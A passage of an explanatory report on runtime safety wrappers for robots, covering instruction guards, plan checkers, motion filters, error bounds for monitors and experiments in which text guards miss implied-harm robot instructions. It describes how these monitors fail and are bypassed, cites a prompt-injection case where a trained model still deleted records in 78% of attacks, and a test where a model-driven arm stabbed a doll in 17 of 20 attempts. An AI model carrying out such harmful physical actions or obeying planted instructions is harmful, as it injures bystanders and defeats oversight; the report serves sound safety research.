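# When a robot's safety filter reports no violations and harm still occurs

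## What does a safety wrapper check, and what does "no violations" mean?

An embodied agent is a system whose outputs move something in the physical world, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a vehicle. Its policy is the learned model that turns observations and instructions into actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that works from camera images and a written instruction. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of paired harmless and harmful robot tasks, writes such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, x)$, the probability of the next action $a_t$ given the images so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $x$. In this benchmark, an action is seven numbers, three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for whether it is open.

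Karne and Balaji (2026) point out in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* that the VLAs they study can only output actions, which cannot express a refusal, so checks on harmful requests sit mostly outside the policy. A wrapper is any runtime check that engineers put around a policy without changing it. The literature also calls wrappers guards, guardrails, filters and monitors. Each wrapper evaluates one or more conditions, called rules, and logs a violation only when it finds a rule broken. An empty log therefore means only that the wrapper found no broken rules during the run, and harm may still have occurred.

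A robot may pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. George Pappas, a professor of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, gives this example in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). He is the senior author of the journal article behind that piece, *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026). One of his co-authors, Barez, adds in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that the tilt, flow rate and trajectory are the same in both cases. If someone tells a robot to pour hot water into the mug on the table, the arm makes the same movement whether the mug stands alone or a person has reached across and covered it with a hand.

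### Four places for a check

A chain of steps connects the request to the wet hand. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain in general form. The instruction, stored context and sensor readings feed a representation of the world, which feeds internal reasoning, then a plan, then an executable action. The action moves the robot and changes its surroundings, which the sensors read again. A wrapper can access this chain at the instruction, the plan, the motor command or the hardware, but not every robot offers all four. In an end-to-end VLA, the world representation, the reasoning and the plan may never appear as separate outputs. A wrapper then has the instruction and images as inputs and the motor command as output.

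An instruction guard scores the text of a request and flags it as harmful if the score passes a threshold. Karne and Balaji test Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were all built for chat, and set each threshold so that the guard flags 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts. A flag can block the whole request but cannot slow the arm or shift the spout. The log holds one result per instruction, and "pour the hot water into the mug" gets the same result on Monday and Tuesday because the text is the same.

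Some safety checks also use camera images. Chen and colleagues use a vision-language model, which reads images and text together, as a judge that either forwards the policy's action or replaces it with a command to hold still. The image means the hand is at least among the inputs. But the judge runs once at the start and then about every 20 steps, so if a hand arrives between runs, the current verdict is based on an image that doesn't show it.

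When a language model writes out a plan first, a wrapper can check it before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a two-stage wrapper tested on a wheeled robot. A designer supplies rules in ordinary language, such as "do not harm humans". In the first stage, while the robot operates, a language model shielded from the user's text reads these rules with a graph of nearby places and objects, and turns them into formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. The second stage translates the proposed plan into a string of symbols and runs it through an automaton derived from the formulas. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan goes through unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard returns the safe specification instead.

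This reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3% to under 2.5% under the attacks that Ravichandran and colleagues tried. They also prove that the output is always safe "as determined by the safety specifications", and they state that safety therefore depends on how well the inferred specification matches what the designer meant. In the kettle example, if the graph has a node for the mug but none for the hand, the formulas don't cover the hand, and the plan passes.

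**Motor command.** A motion filter checks each motor command against physical constraints and alters it if needed. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the filter as an operator that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns a corrected action, at every time step, before the robot moves. The aim is to keep the robot inside a safe set of states while changing the command as little as possible. AEGIS, the filter that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, designed for VLAs, solves this problem for each command $u_{\text{vla}}$ from the policy:

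$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{vla}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $h$ is a control barrier function, which is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The condition limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as the robot nears the edge of the safe set. If the policy's command meets the condition, the wrapper sends it to the motors unchanged and logs no intervention.

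Everything then depends on what goes into $h$. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) it is

$$h(z_t) = d(z_t, \mathcal{O}_t) - d_{\text{safe}},$$

the smallest distance between the robot and the obstacles, less a fixed margin. There is no term for temperature, and none for water that has left the kettle. If the margin is, say, 5 cm and the arm and kettle stay 10 cm clear of the hand, $h$ is positive from start to finish while the water runs onto the skin.

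A safety wrapper doesn't also check the meaning of the act at this point, largely because it has too little time. AEGIS ran in simulation at 20 commands a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, therefore describes two loops, a fast one that handles geometry and a slow one in which a language model works through rules and plans.

**Hardware.** The last limits in the chain do not depend on the instruction. A controller compares a measurement, such as the arm's position, with a fixed number and stops the machine if the measurement crosses it. The log records the stop. According to Alexander Robey in the Penn Engineering piece, this was often enough for older robots because engineers could anticipate most risks. Researchers still rely on such limits. When Chen and colleagues ran their tasks on a real arm, they bounded the workspace and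 kept an operator beside an emergency stop. On Tuesday the arm is well inside its workspace, so it trips no limit of this kind.

Barez wants stronger versions, including zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Such a zone would probably prevent Tuesday's pour, provided that something locates the person, but it would also prevent the robot from handing that person a cup. Widening the zone reduces misses (harmful acts permitted) but increases false blocks (harmless acts stopped).

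### What an empty log asserts

A little notation makes the claim exact. It comes from Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review that Barak Or wrote as founder and chief executive of the company STATE16. Let $a_t$ be the proposed action and $s_t$ the state estimate, that is, the system's working picture of the robot and its surroundings. Rule $k$ holds when $c_k(a_t, s_t) \le 0$. An empty log then asserts that

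$$c_k(a_t, s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every rule } k \text{ and every step } t \text{ that the wrapper checked.}$$

This statement does not include the true state of the room or any harm for which nobody wrote a $c_k$. Instead of just a list of violations, Or recommends a much fuller record that includes the observations, the proposed action, the state estimate, the health of the sensors, the active constraints, the decision and its timing. This would help an investigator far more, but if a camera never captured the hand, a longer record of the camera's observations will not contain it either.

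There are four ways for the statement to be true while someone gets hurt.

1. The wrapper cannot register the difference. The text guard receives one sentence for both days, and a check that gives one answer to one input must get Monday or Tuesday wrong, an error with an exact lower bound that no tuning removes. Motives produce the same problem. Turning on a stove is harmless, Karne and Balaji note, until the purpose is to burn someone, and the purpose may be nowhere in the scene.

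2. The harm lies in a sequence or an omission. A robot may fill a mug, carry it across the room and set it down at the edge of a low table where a toddler plays, and each step can satisfy every rule that looks at one step at a time. Or it may simply keep the kettle tilted after the mug is full. Its commands are then all commands not to move, which a distance rule accepts without exception, and the mug overflows.

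3. The physical model or the state estimate is wrong. Or works through a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. With a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, it needs 0.95 m to stop. An obstruction to its view leaves only 0.8 m of clearance that it can rely on, so it ought not to proceed. But if the controller treats an outdated map as valid, the aisle looks free and the check passes. The rule was the right one and the arithmetic was correct.

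4. No rule covers the harm. A filter may track the hand to the millimetre and still hold only a rule about distance. Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, give the case of a hallway that calls for different driving when it is crowded, when it is empty and when there is an emergency. A rule that someone fixed with the empty hallway in mind can hold throughout a crowded one.

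One accident can have several of these causes, and the right repair depends on which ones are present. A new rule against pouring hot liquid on people fixes the fourth problem, but it doesn't help a text guard, whose inputs include no information about where a person's hand is. A better camera may fix the first or third problem, but it doesn't help a filter whose only rule concerns distance. Some errors are mathematically unavoidable, because any check that receives identical inputs from a safe situation and a harmful one must misjudge one of them. Others come from gaps in the design, such as a missing rule about scalding, which a designer could have added.

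### Or's definition of a silent failure, and a wider one

Or has given the failure a formal definition. His wrapper is a function $G$ that takes the proposed action, the state estimate, the set of active constraints $\mathcal{C}_t$ and the runtime evidence $e_t$, such as sensor health and uncertainty. It returns a decision $\rho_t$: authorize, modify, block, fall back to a substitute action, or escalate to a human. Now let $\bar s_t$ be the true state. Set $M_t = 1$ if $G(a_t, \bar s_t, \mathcal{C}_t, e_t)$ comes out as "authorize", and $M_t = 0$ if not. Set $V_t = 1$ if the evidence is good enough to justify physical action, and $V_t = 0$ if not. Or's indicator $F_t$ equals 1, which marks a silent physical-action failure, exactly when

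$$\rho_t = \text{authorize} \quad \text{and} \quad M_t V_t = 0.$$

This failure occurs when the system allows an action even though the same check would have stopped it given the true state, or even though the evidence was too poor to act on. The failure is silent, according to Or, because the system keeps operating while the action it has accepted is invalid.

The definition fits the warehouse robot exactly, and it is practical to apply in a simulator. The true state is available there, so an evaluator can run $G$ a second time on the true values to get $M_t$, without arguing separately about what counts as harm.

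That second run replaces the state estimate but keeps the same constraints, so it misses harm that the constraints don't cover. If Tuesday's pour had perfect sensors and a filter whose only rule was about distance, the estimate would be correct, the evidence would be sound, and the rule would hold in both the estimated and true states. Then $M_t = 1$, $V_t = 1$ and $F_t = 0$, so the definition would count no silent failure even though the person's hand was burned. It also misses harm that builds up over several permitted steps, unless some constraint covers enough future steps. The limits of runtime checks that Or lists do include incomplete constraints, and his proposed evaluation measures refer to an outside "oracle" that decides which actions were valid, but the formula doesn't include one.

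Under a wider definition, a silent failure occurs when the wrapper permits an act and logs no violation, but an independent check of the outcome finds that the act did harm. The check is independent if it uses neither the wrapper's rules nor its log. It could be a person watching the video or a simulator test of where the objects ended up. In this report, "silent failure" has this wider meaning unless qualified.

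The wider definition requires someone to define harm and then look for it, which is more work than running $G$ twice. It also doesn't include every case that Or's definition does. A robot that drives on a stale map down an aisle that happens to be empty has failed silently by his formula, since $V_t = 0$, but it hurt nobody and an outcome check would find nothing. In the case of the scalded hand, an outcome check would find the harm, but Or's formula would not count it as a silent failure.

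## Can a wrapper tell a harmful act from a harmless one that looks the same to it?

In the kettle example, the robot pours once into an uncovered mug and once onto a hand covering the mug. A wrapper that receives only the written request and the arm's joint angles gets the same input both times. Its output depends only on its input, so it must permit both pours or block both. If it permits both, someone gets burned, and if it blocks both, it also stops a pour that would have hurt nobody.

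Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove this for filters that work from a latent, a list of numbers into which a learned encoder compresses each observation. Write $x$ for the true state, $g(x)$ for what the sensors record and $E$ for the encoder, so that the latent is $\Phi(x) = E(g(x))$. A filter $r$ judges a proposed action $u$ from the latent and the action alone. Then

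$$\Phi(x) = \Phi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; r(\Phi(x), u) = r(\Phi(x'), u),$$

$$g(x) = g(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(x) = \Phi(x').$$

The first line implies that if $u$ is safe in $x$ but leads to a failure in $x'$, and the two states share a latent, every such filter is wrong about $u$ in at least one of them. The second line implies that states the sensors record identically always share a latent. Adding another encoder can recover detail that the first one discarded, but not detail that the camera never captured.

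Many filters discard useful detail by design. Filters built on geometry usually don't distinguish objects by what they are or how dangerous they are, according to *CRA* (2026), a paper on visual navigation. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) describes a filter whose language model receives only a list of object labels, and another, CORE, that computes the same hazard regions for a scene regardless of the robot's task. CORE would place the same restrictions on an arm carrying a sponge as on one carrying boiling water. Here the missing information is available, and a designer could pass it to the filter.

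### The bound for a wrapper that may randomise

A wrapper could also toss a coin, which would stop some of the harmful pours and let some of the harmless ones through. To find out how much this can gain, let $P_1(z)$ be the probability of input $z$ among harmful cases and $P_0(z)$ its probability among harmless ones. The input includes everything that the decision depends on, such as stored images and earlier verdicts. Let $\varphi(z)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the probability that the wrapper blocks when it receives $z$. The miss rate $m$ is the share of harmful acts that it permits, and the false-block rate $f$ is the share of harmless acts that it stops:

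$$m = \sum_z P_1(z)\,(1 - \varphi(z)), \qquad f = \sum_z P_0(z)\,\varphi(z).$$

The probabilities $P_1(z)$ sum to 1, so adding the two rates gives

$$m + f = 1 - \sum_z \varphi(z)\,\big(P_1(z) - P_0(z)\big).$$

The errors are smallest when the last sum is largest. Since $\varphi(z)$ can't leave the range from 0 to 1, the best choice is to block every input that is more probable among harmful cases and permit the rest. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions,

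$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \sum_{z:\,P_1(z) > P_0(z)} \big(P_1(z) - P_0(z)\big),$$

and no choice of $\varphi$ makes it larger. Therefore

$$m + f \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

For any yes-or-no question about the wrapper's input, such as "Is there a hand in the image?", we can compare how often the answer is yes in harmful cases and in harmless ones. The total variation distance is the largest difference across all such questions. It is 0 when the answer to every question is yes equally often in both groups, and 1 when some question separates the groups perfectly.

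In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) proves the same inequality for software that monitors language models, and notes that it is the classical Bayes bound for two equally likely and equally costly cases. In Xu's version, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful cases blocked and the share of harmless cases approved) can't exceed $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$. This limit doesn't depend on the model inside the monitor, so a more capable model can get closer to it but can't exceed it.

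Even calculating risk perfectly doesn't help here. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines an ideal monitor and notes that it can still misjudge the danger. In its example, an aircraft is landing, and the monitor has the perceived positions of vehicles on the ground but not their true ones.

### The numbers for the kettle

Suppose the wrapper receives only text and joint angles, and people phrase their requests the same way whether or not a hand is over the mug. The distance is then 0, so $m + f \ge 1$. A wrapper that blocks 90% of harmful pours has a miss rate of 0.1, so it must also block at least 90% of harmless ones. In a household with 1,000 pours, of which 10 would burn someone, it would prevent nine burns and block at least 891 of the 990 harmless pours. A wrapper that ignored its input and blocked each pour with probability 0.9 would achieve the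 same rates on average.

If we add a camera that shows the hand in 80% of harmful cases and never in harmless ones, and the images are otherwise alike, the distance rises to 0.8 and the two error rates can sum to as little as 0.2. The best rule is to block whenever a hand is visible, which misses 20% of harmful pours and stops no harmless ones.

This doesn't mean that a designer can divide the 0.2 between the two errors as they like. To catch more of the harmful pours, the wrapper has to start blocking images without a hand. If it blocks a share $q$ of these, then

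$$m = 0.2\,(1 - q), \qquad f = q.$$

Reducing the miss rate from 20% to 10% requires $q = 0.5$, so the wrapper also blocks half of all harmless pours. Reducing it to zero requires blocking every pour. The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two error rates, and a pair of rates can satisfy it and still be impossible to achieve.

The figures also depend on what harmless pours look like. Suppose a hand appears in 5% of them because people steady the mug by its handle, and the wrapper has no input that separates a hand on the handle from a hand over the rim. The distance then falls to 0.75.

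### Theorems about gates around learned controllers

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, derive the bound for wrappers around controllers such as learned policies and language-model planners. Their paper, a draft from a robotics laboratory in Shenyang, is purely theoretical. They consider two possible states, $x$ and $x'$, and an action that is acceptable in $x$ but not in $x'$. An acceptable action keeps to the safety requirement and leaves a separately certified recovery mode usable. Let $\bar\alpha$ be a ceiling on the probability that, in state $x'$, the wrapper approves a set of actions containing an unacceptable one. Let $1 - \beta$ be the required probability of approving the action in $x$, where it is fine. Then

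$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between what the wrapper can observe in the two states. The result also covers wrappers that probe before deciding, for example by moving a sensor, if $\delta$ is the distance that the best permitted probing could achieve.

Wan and colleagues also prove a positive theorem. Suppose the wrapper computes a whole set of approved actions without relying on the policy's own claims, and the robot executes either an action in that set or the recovery mode. The probability of any safety violation during a run of $T$ steps is then at most

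$$\Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

Here $\Gamma$ bounds the chance that the true state ever leaves the wrapper's range of estimates, $\varepsilon_t$ bounds the chance that the wrapper approves an action at step $t$ that is unacceptable for some state in that range, and $\eta$ bounds the chance that the safety argument made at design time fails. The guarantee holds for any policy, including a hostile one or one swapped in during a run, if the policy can reach the motors only through the wrapper and the three bounds hold whatever the policy does.

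Testing proposals one at a time doesn't give this guarantee. If a test wrongly admits each bad action with probability 0.05, and the policy keeps proposing new actions until one passes, the chance of admitting a bad action is $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$ after ten bad proposals and 0.92 after fifty. These figures assume independent errors. If the errors always coincide, the chance stays at 0.05. Planners commonly retry after a rejection, so a low error rate per proposal can understate the risk per task.

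The positive theorem is useful only if the wrapper can keep its risk low without blocking nearly everything, and that depends on the information it has. Mootz and colleagues use logged data to measure how many safe transitions a filter has to refuse in order to block the hazardous ones. They group similar latents and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the logged hazards has to refuse at least that share of the safe transitions. For example, if 150 of the 1,000 safe transitions in a log share a cell with a hazardous one, the filter has to refuse at least 150.

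They then compared three designs in a simple navigation task, where a ball must get past a block. The encoders received images of 64 by 64 pixels. One design trained a safety classifier on the latent of an existing world model (a model that predicts what happens next). Another added safety labels to the world model's own training. The third trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. All three had the same calibrated limit on accepting a hazard. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. Some of the other designs' false refusals therefore came from their encoders, and a designer could remove them without buying a better camera.

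The calibration is valid for any encoder, but it assumes that the hazards used to set the threshold are statistically like those the robot will meet. Limiting misses to 5% requires at least 19 held-out hazards. With a poor encoder, the same limit on misses holds, but the wrapper blocks more harmless actions.

### Missing intent and authority

A camera can't show whether the person giving an order has the right to give it. Li and Zhao (2026) make a similar argument about software agents in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They argue that training a chatbot to refuse works because the harm of a text is in the text itself. When an agent deletes a record, the harm depends on how the authority that the action $a$ exercises, $\mathrm{auth}(a)$, relates to the authority $A$ that the user granted. An action oversteps when $\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$. The command to delete user 7731 reads the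 same whether an administrator ordered it or an attacker planted it in a document that the agent retrieved.

Li and Zhao infer that no training on inputs and outputs can make actions safe if the inputs leave out intent and authority. In one case they cite, a model trained to reject planted instructions carried out such deletions in 78% of attacks, while the original model refused. They propose an external check that holds a record of $A$ and compares each action with it. Their argument therefore supports using a wrapper rather than relying on the model's training, provided that someone supplies that record.

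The inference holds only if the total variation distance is 0. Forbidden requests often differ in wording from permitted ones, and a model can learn to use the difference. Li and Zhao call what it learns a surface correlate. They have evidence that such correlates are fragile, since a single word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. But a fragile correlate still carries some information, and the bound allows partial success in proportion to that information.

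The point about authority applies well to robots. "Open the medicine cabinet" is the same sentence whether a parent or a six-year-old says it, and a wrapper needs both the speaker's identity and a list of permissions to treat the two requests differently. The point about purpose also applies, as in Karne and Balaji's example of someone who wants the stove on to burn a person.

The scalded hand is a different case because the harm doesn't depend on who gave the order. The robot's owner may have every right to order tea, and the water still burns anyone in its way. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey by Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), argues that small differences in pose, contact or material can give identical actions very different consequences. It concludes that checking before execution is fundamentally insufficient. The bound supports the narrower conclusion that such a check fails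 to the extent that the relevant difference doesn't reach its input. A sensor can sometimes supply a fact about the room, but a grant of authority has to come from a person or a record.

Li and Zhao's remedy is also harder to apply to a robot. Software tools have names and scopes, so a check can distinguish access to one folder from access to a whole account, but a motor command of seven numbers has neither. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a wrapper that instead checks registered capabilities with declared permissions and risk levels. It rejected no legitimate action in 1,000 simulated trials, but the paper attributes this to the simulation's clean boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions and predicts false rejections in real use. The wrapper also let through 17 unauthorised actions where the violation depended on context, such as the use of a registered capability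 in the wrong environment.

Mistakes are also more serious, because no sandbox can contain a physical action and many physical actions can't be undone (*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, 2026). Li and Zhao themselves list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem, and "tidy the kitchen" is a very open-ended task.

### Does Rice's theorem rule out a reliable wrapper?

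In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), of the company Mashin, makes the much broader claim that a runtime monitor can't always tell whether a program is about to break a policy, unless someone limits the kinds of program it has to watch. McCann infers this from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, except for trivial properties that all programs have or none do.

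A program could run an arbitrary calculation and, if the calculation ever finishes, swing a robot's arm at a bystander. An algorithm that could always determine in advance whether such a program will swing the arm could also determine whether any calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs.

A wrapper at the motors doesn't have to predict any of this. If the calculation never finishes, no swing command arrives. If it finishes, the wrapper checks the command against its rule, for example by computing a distance and comparing it with a margin. This takes a limited amount of arithmetic on one command, in one run that has so far lasted a finite number of steps. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) credits Schneider (2000) with showing that monitors of this sort can enforce some safety rules on running programs.

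Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that, for agents that write and run code, no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one and block nothing else. In their model, the agent submits whole programs, and the guardrail has to work out what a program would do from its text. The result applies to a robot whose language model writes control code if a wrapper must approve the code before it runs. It doesn't rule out a guardrail that errs on only one side, such as one that stops every dangerous program by refusing all programs.

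Real computers also have limited memory, and engineers can limit each program's running time. Franco and Gershenson show that the question becomes decidable with limits on the agent and on the dangerous programs. It remains intractable in general (PSPACE-complete), so the time needed to answer it can become impractical as the limits increase. With these limits, the guardrail also doesn't check for dangerous programs that are too slow for one computer, though they may do harm on a faster one.

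McCann concedes that restricted languages can make the question decidable. His remedy is to have programs submit structured requests, which a single gate then checks. RoboGuard, the plan checker by Ravichandran and colleagues, already does something similar when it runs a finite plan through an automaton. McCann adds that his gate would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. A request to tilt the kettle by ten degrees could have every required permission, and the tilt could still scald someone.

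For robots, the theorem is still a reason not to approve arbitrary code in advance and then leave it unsupervised. The theorem doesn't apply to a wrapper that checks each command as it arrives, but that wrapper must then be able to stop the motion, and a heavy arm that is already moving may not stop in time.

The two pours pose a different problem, which more computation wouldn't solve. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes this distinction for radio networks. If two states produce identical observations, reducing noise or adding computing power won't help tell them apart.

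### The "harm floor" of filtered language models

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, claim that harm persists for another reason. They study language models whose safety training makes harmful outputs rarer without making any of them impossible. Each model has a filter that may query it at most $q$ times per prompt before selecting an output. According to their proposition, for every $q$ there is a positive number $c_q$ below which no such filter can push the rate of harmful outputs.

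A filter that ignores the model and always returns a fixed refusal is a counterexample to the proposition as stated, because it never produces harmful output. If the filter has to return one of the model's own samples, the probability of harmful output does have a floor, since all the samples may be harmful, but that floor can be tiny. For example, if each of 16 samples is harmful with probability 0.42, independently of the others and for every prompt, the chance that all 16 are harmful is $0.42^{16}$, or about one in a million.

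Two of the theorems behind the proposition are also weaker than the general claim. The first shows that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, then for some models no efficient filter can closely match an ideal filter that removes every harmful output and keeps the rest in their original proportions. A filter that refuses everything also fails to match this ideal, so failing to match it doesn't imply that harm gets through. The second theorem gives a lower bound of order $d/m$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the harmful class and $m$ is the number of queries. This bound shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows.

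The experiments can't settle this question. The main filters ranked outputs largely by keywords, and a keyword-based rule also decided which outputs counted as harmful. With the simplest filter, the harmful rate for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.42 at one query to 0.28 at 16 and 0.26 at 64. For a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 0.24 to 0.12 and then 0.09, so it still dropped by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries. A levelling-off could come from weak filters, or from prompts that the model nearly always answers in a way the rule labels harmful. A guardrail that combined several kinds of check also left some harm. Dutt and colleagues caution that their figures are not definitive lower bounds.

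If a robot's wrapper must always forward one of the policy's own proposals, it can't prevent harm when all of them are harmful. It needs a safe action of its own, which is why the wrapper that Chen and colleagues tested could replace the policy's action with a command to hold still.

### Sensing, asking and refusing

The bound holds for a fixed set of inputs, and designers can change the inputs. A second camera above the table might show most of the hands that the first one misses. More images from the same camera help less. Wan and colleagues calculate that their ceiling on the distance grows only with the square root of the number of observations in a simple model with linear measurements and Gaussian noise. If the ceiling is 0.05 for one observation, it is 0.5 for 100. If the hand is hidden from every view the robot can get, the distance stays at 0 however many observations the robot makes.

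Sometimes a system has the information it needs to recognize a harmful act but doesn't use it. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) examines a control loop in which a general-purpose model moves a robot arm and no step checks whether the instruction is acceptable. It cites tests on real hardware in which GPT-6 Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions and stabbed a baby doll in 17 of 20 attempts. The proposed check shows the same model the camera frames before the first motion and asks whether it would carry out the instruction. The wording of an order to stab a doll is enough to show the problem, so no theorem made those failures unavoidable.

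If the robot asks the user a question, the wrapper gets the answer as an additional input. Suppose the robot asks whether anyone's hand is near the mug, and users say yes in 95% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. The distance between the wrapper's inputs in the two kinds of case is then at least 0.9, so its rates of missed harms and false alarms can sum to 0.1 or less. This works for accidents, but a user who wants to burn someone will give the same answer as a user who wants tea, so the answer won't help the wrapper tell them apart.

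If a wrapper refuses a whole class of acts, such as pouring hot liquid, its miss rate is 0 and its false-block rate is 1. This meets the bound without beating it, and makes the robot safer but less useful. Refusal can be a sensible choice when the act is rarely needed and the harm is severe.

There are better options if the robot can act safely without resolving the uncertainty. Wan and colleagues point out that a designer may be able to rule out the dangerous state in advance, for instance with a barrier that keeps hands away from where the robot pours. The robot may also have an action that is acceptable in both states, such as putting the kettle down beside the mug and letting the person pour.

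If no such action exists, only the recovery mode is left, and it has to be safe too. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) warns that abrupt braking can spill a hot drink and that freezing can destabilise a robot. With the kettle, the wrapper has to block the pour before the spout tips, because an arm that stops mid-pour keeps pouring.

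## How much harm do instruction guards let through in experiments?

A guard that reads only the text of a request can still work well if people word harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Karne and Balaji tested how well current guards tell the two apart by changing only the stated purpose of a task. They took five tasks from LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks in one kitchen scene, such as turning on a stove. For each task, a language model wrote 15 reasons why someone who meant to hurt a person or an animal might want it done. Each reason has three versions. One implies the harm, one states it as a fact, and one announces it as the aim. A fourth version, the control, gives a harmless reason of about the same length. All four versions describe the task itself in identical words.

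Two language models checked every version, and 51 of the 75 reasons passed. The guards scored all 51. For the robot runs, Karne and Balaji drew seven reasons per task and ran each version from five starting layouts, for a total of 175 runs per version. The policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. A run counts as completed if the simulator detects the goal condition, such as the stove's knob being in the "on" position, within 300 steps.

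$\pi_{0.5}$ completed 97.1% of the control runs, 95.4% of those with implied harm, 96.6% with stated harm and 95.4% with announced harm. The robot did the task whatever the purpose. The three text guards, at thresholds set on harmless chat prompts, gave these results:

| Guard | Flagged, implied | Flagged, stated | Flagged, announced | Leaked, implied | Leaked, stated | Leaked, announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
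| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 33% | 92% | 87% | 66% | 11% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 98% | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 2% | 94% | 95% | 94% | 9% |

The leak rate is the share of harmful runs in which the robot completes the task and the guard raises no flag. WildGuard flagged none of the implied requests, so its leak rate on them equals the robot's completion rate. No guard flagged any of the control instructions. With 51 instructions per version, a guard that flagged none could have a true flag rate of up to 7%, but the gap between implied and announced harm is far larger than that.

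Karne and Balaji also tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, a much larger guard that reasons through a written policy before deciding. It flagged at most 2% of the implied requests. Across the three harmful versions, 69% or 74% of runs leaked, depending on the policy, slightly more than with the smaller guards.

A leak in this study is not quite a silent failure, because the simulated kitchen has no child or pet in it. The simulation can show that the stove is on, but not that anyone got burned. The leak rate also covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't estimate how often a robot in a real home would hurt someone, which depends on how often people make such requests.

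### Ambiguous requests or failing guards?

If the implied requests were ambiguous, the guards might have been right to pass them. To check whether they were, two people labelled 200 instructions, 50 of each kind, without knowing which version they were reading. They saw an intent to harm in 82% of the implied requests, 96% of the stated ones, all of the announced ones and 10% of the controls.

Most of the implied harm that the guards missed could have been detected from the text. Human annotators, who had only the text, had a miss rate of 0.18 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 on implied harm, which sum to 0.28. By the error bound, ambiguity in the text can therefore account for a sum of at most about 0.28. The guards' rates summed to between 0.94 and 1.00, and a guard that ignored its input would score 1.00.

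The human figures are rough. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement). Three quarters of the instructions they read were harmful, which may have made them more suspicious than someone reading ordinary requests.

They were also allowed more false alarms than the guards. Karne and Balaji reset the guards' thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions from ASIMOV, a benchmark of robot scenarios. When the guards were set to flag one or two of the 71, between 50% and 90% of the implied-harm runs still leaked. When they were set to flag seven, or about 10%, the leak rate fell to 13% for WildGuard, 33% for Qwen3Guard and 62% for Llama Guard 3.

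At this looser setting, WildGuard flagged 5 of the 51 controls, about the same share as the annotators did, and let through about as little implied harm as they did. So WildGuard's scores already contained much of the information needed to detect implied harm, but the chat threshold discarded it. This isn't true of Llama Guard 3, which still missed most of the implied harm. Qwen3Guard improved, but it also flagged 13 of the controls. These comparisons are imprecise because each threshold depends on a handful of instructions. For Qwen3Guard at the strictest robot setting, the 95% interval for the leak rate runs from 44% to 98%.

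A false-alarm rate of 10% would be hard to tolerate. If a household's requests resembled those in ASIMOV and someone gave the robot 50 harmless instructions a day, the guard would block about five of them.

Retraining may be a better remedy than a looser threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports the same pattern in chat models, where guards flagged fewer requests as the wording softened, even though the intent stayed the same. Training one guard on softly worded requests restored much of the lost detection, but it also raised false alarms on harmless text.

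### Reading the policy's activations

A monitor could instead read the policy's activations, the numbers the network computes between its inputs and an action. Karne and Balaji trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each use one direction in these numbers, to separate announced harm from the controls. They tested each probe on a task they had left out of its training.

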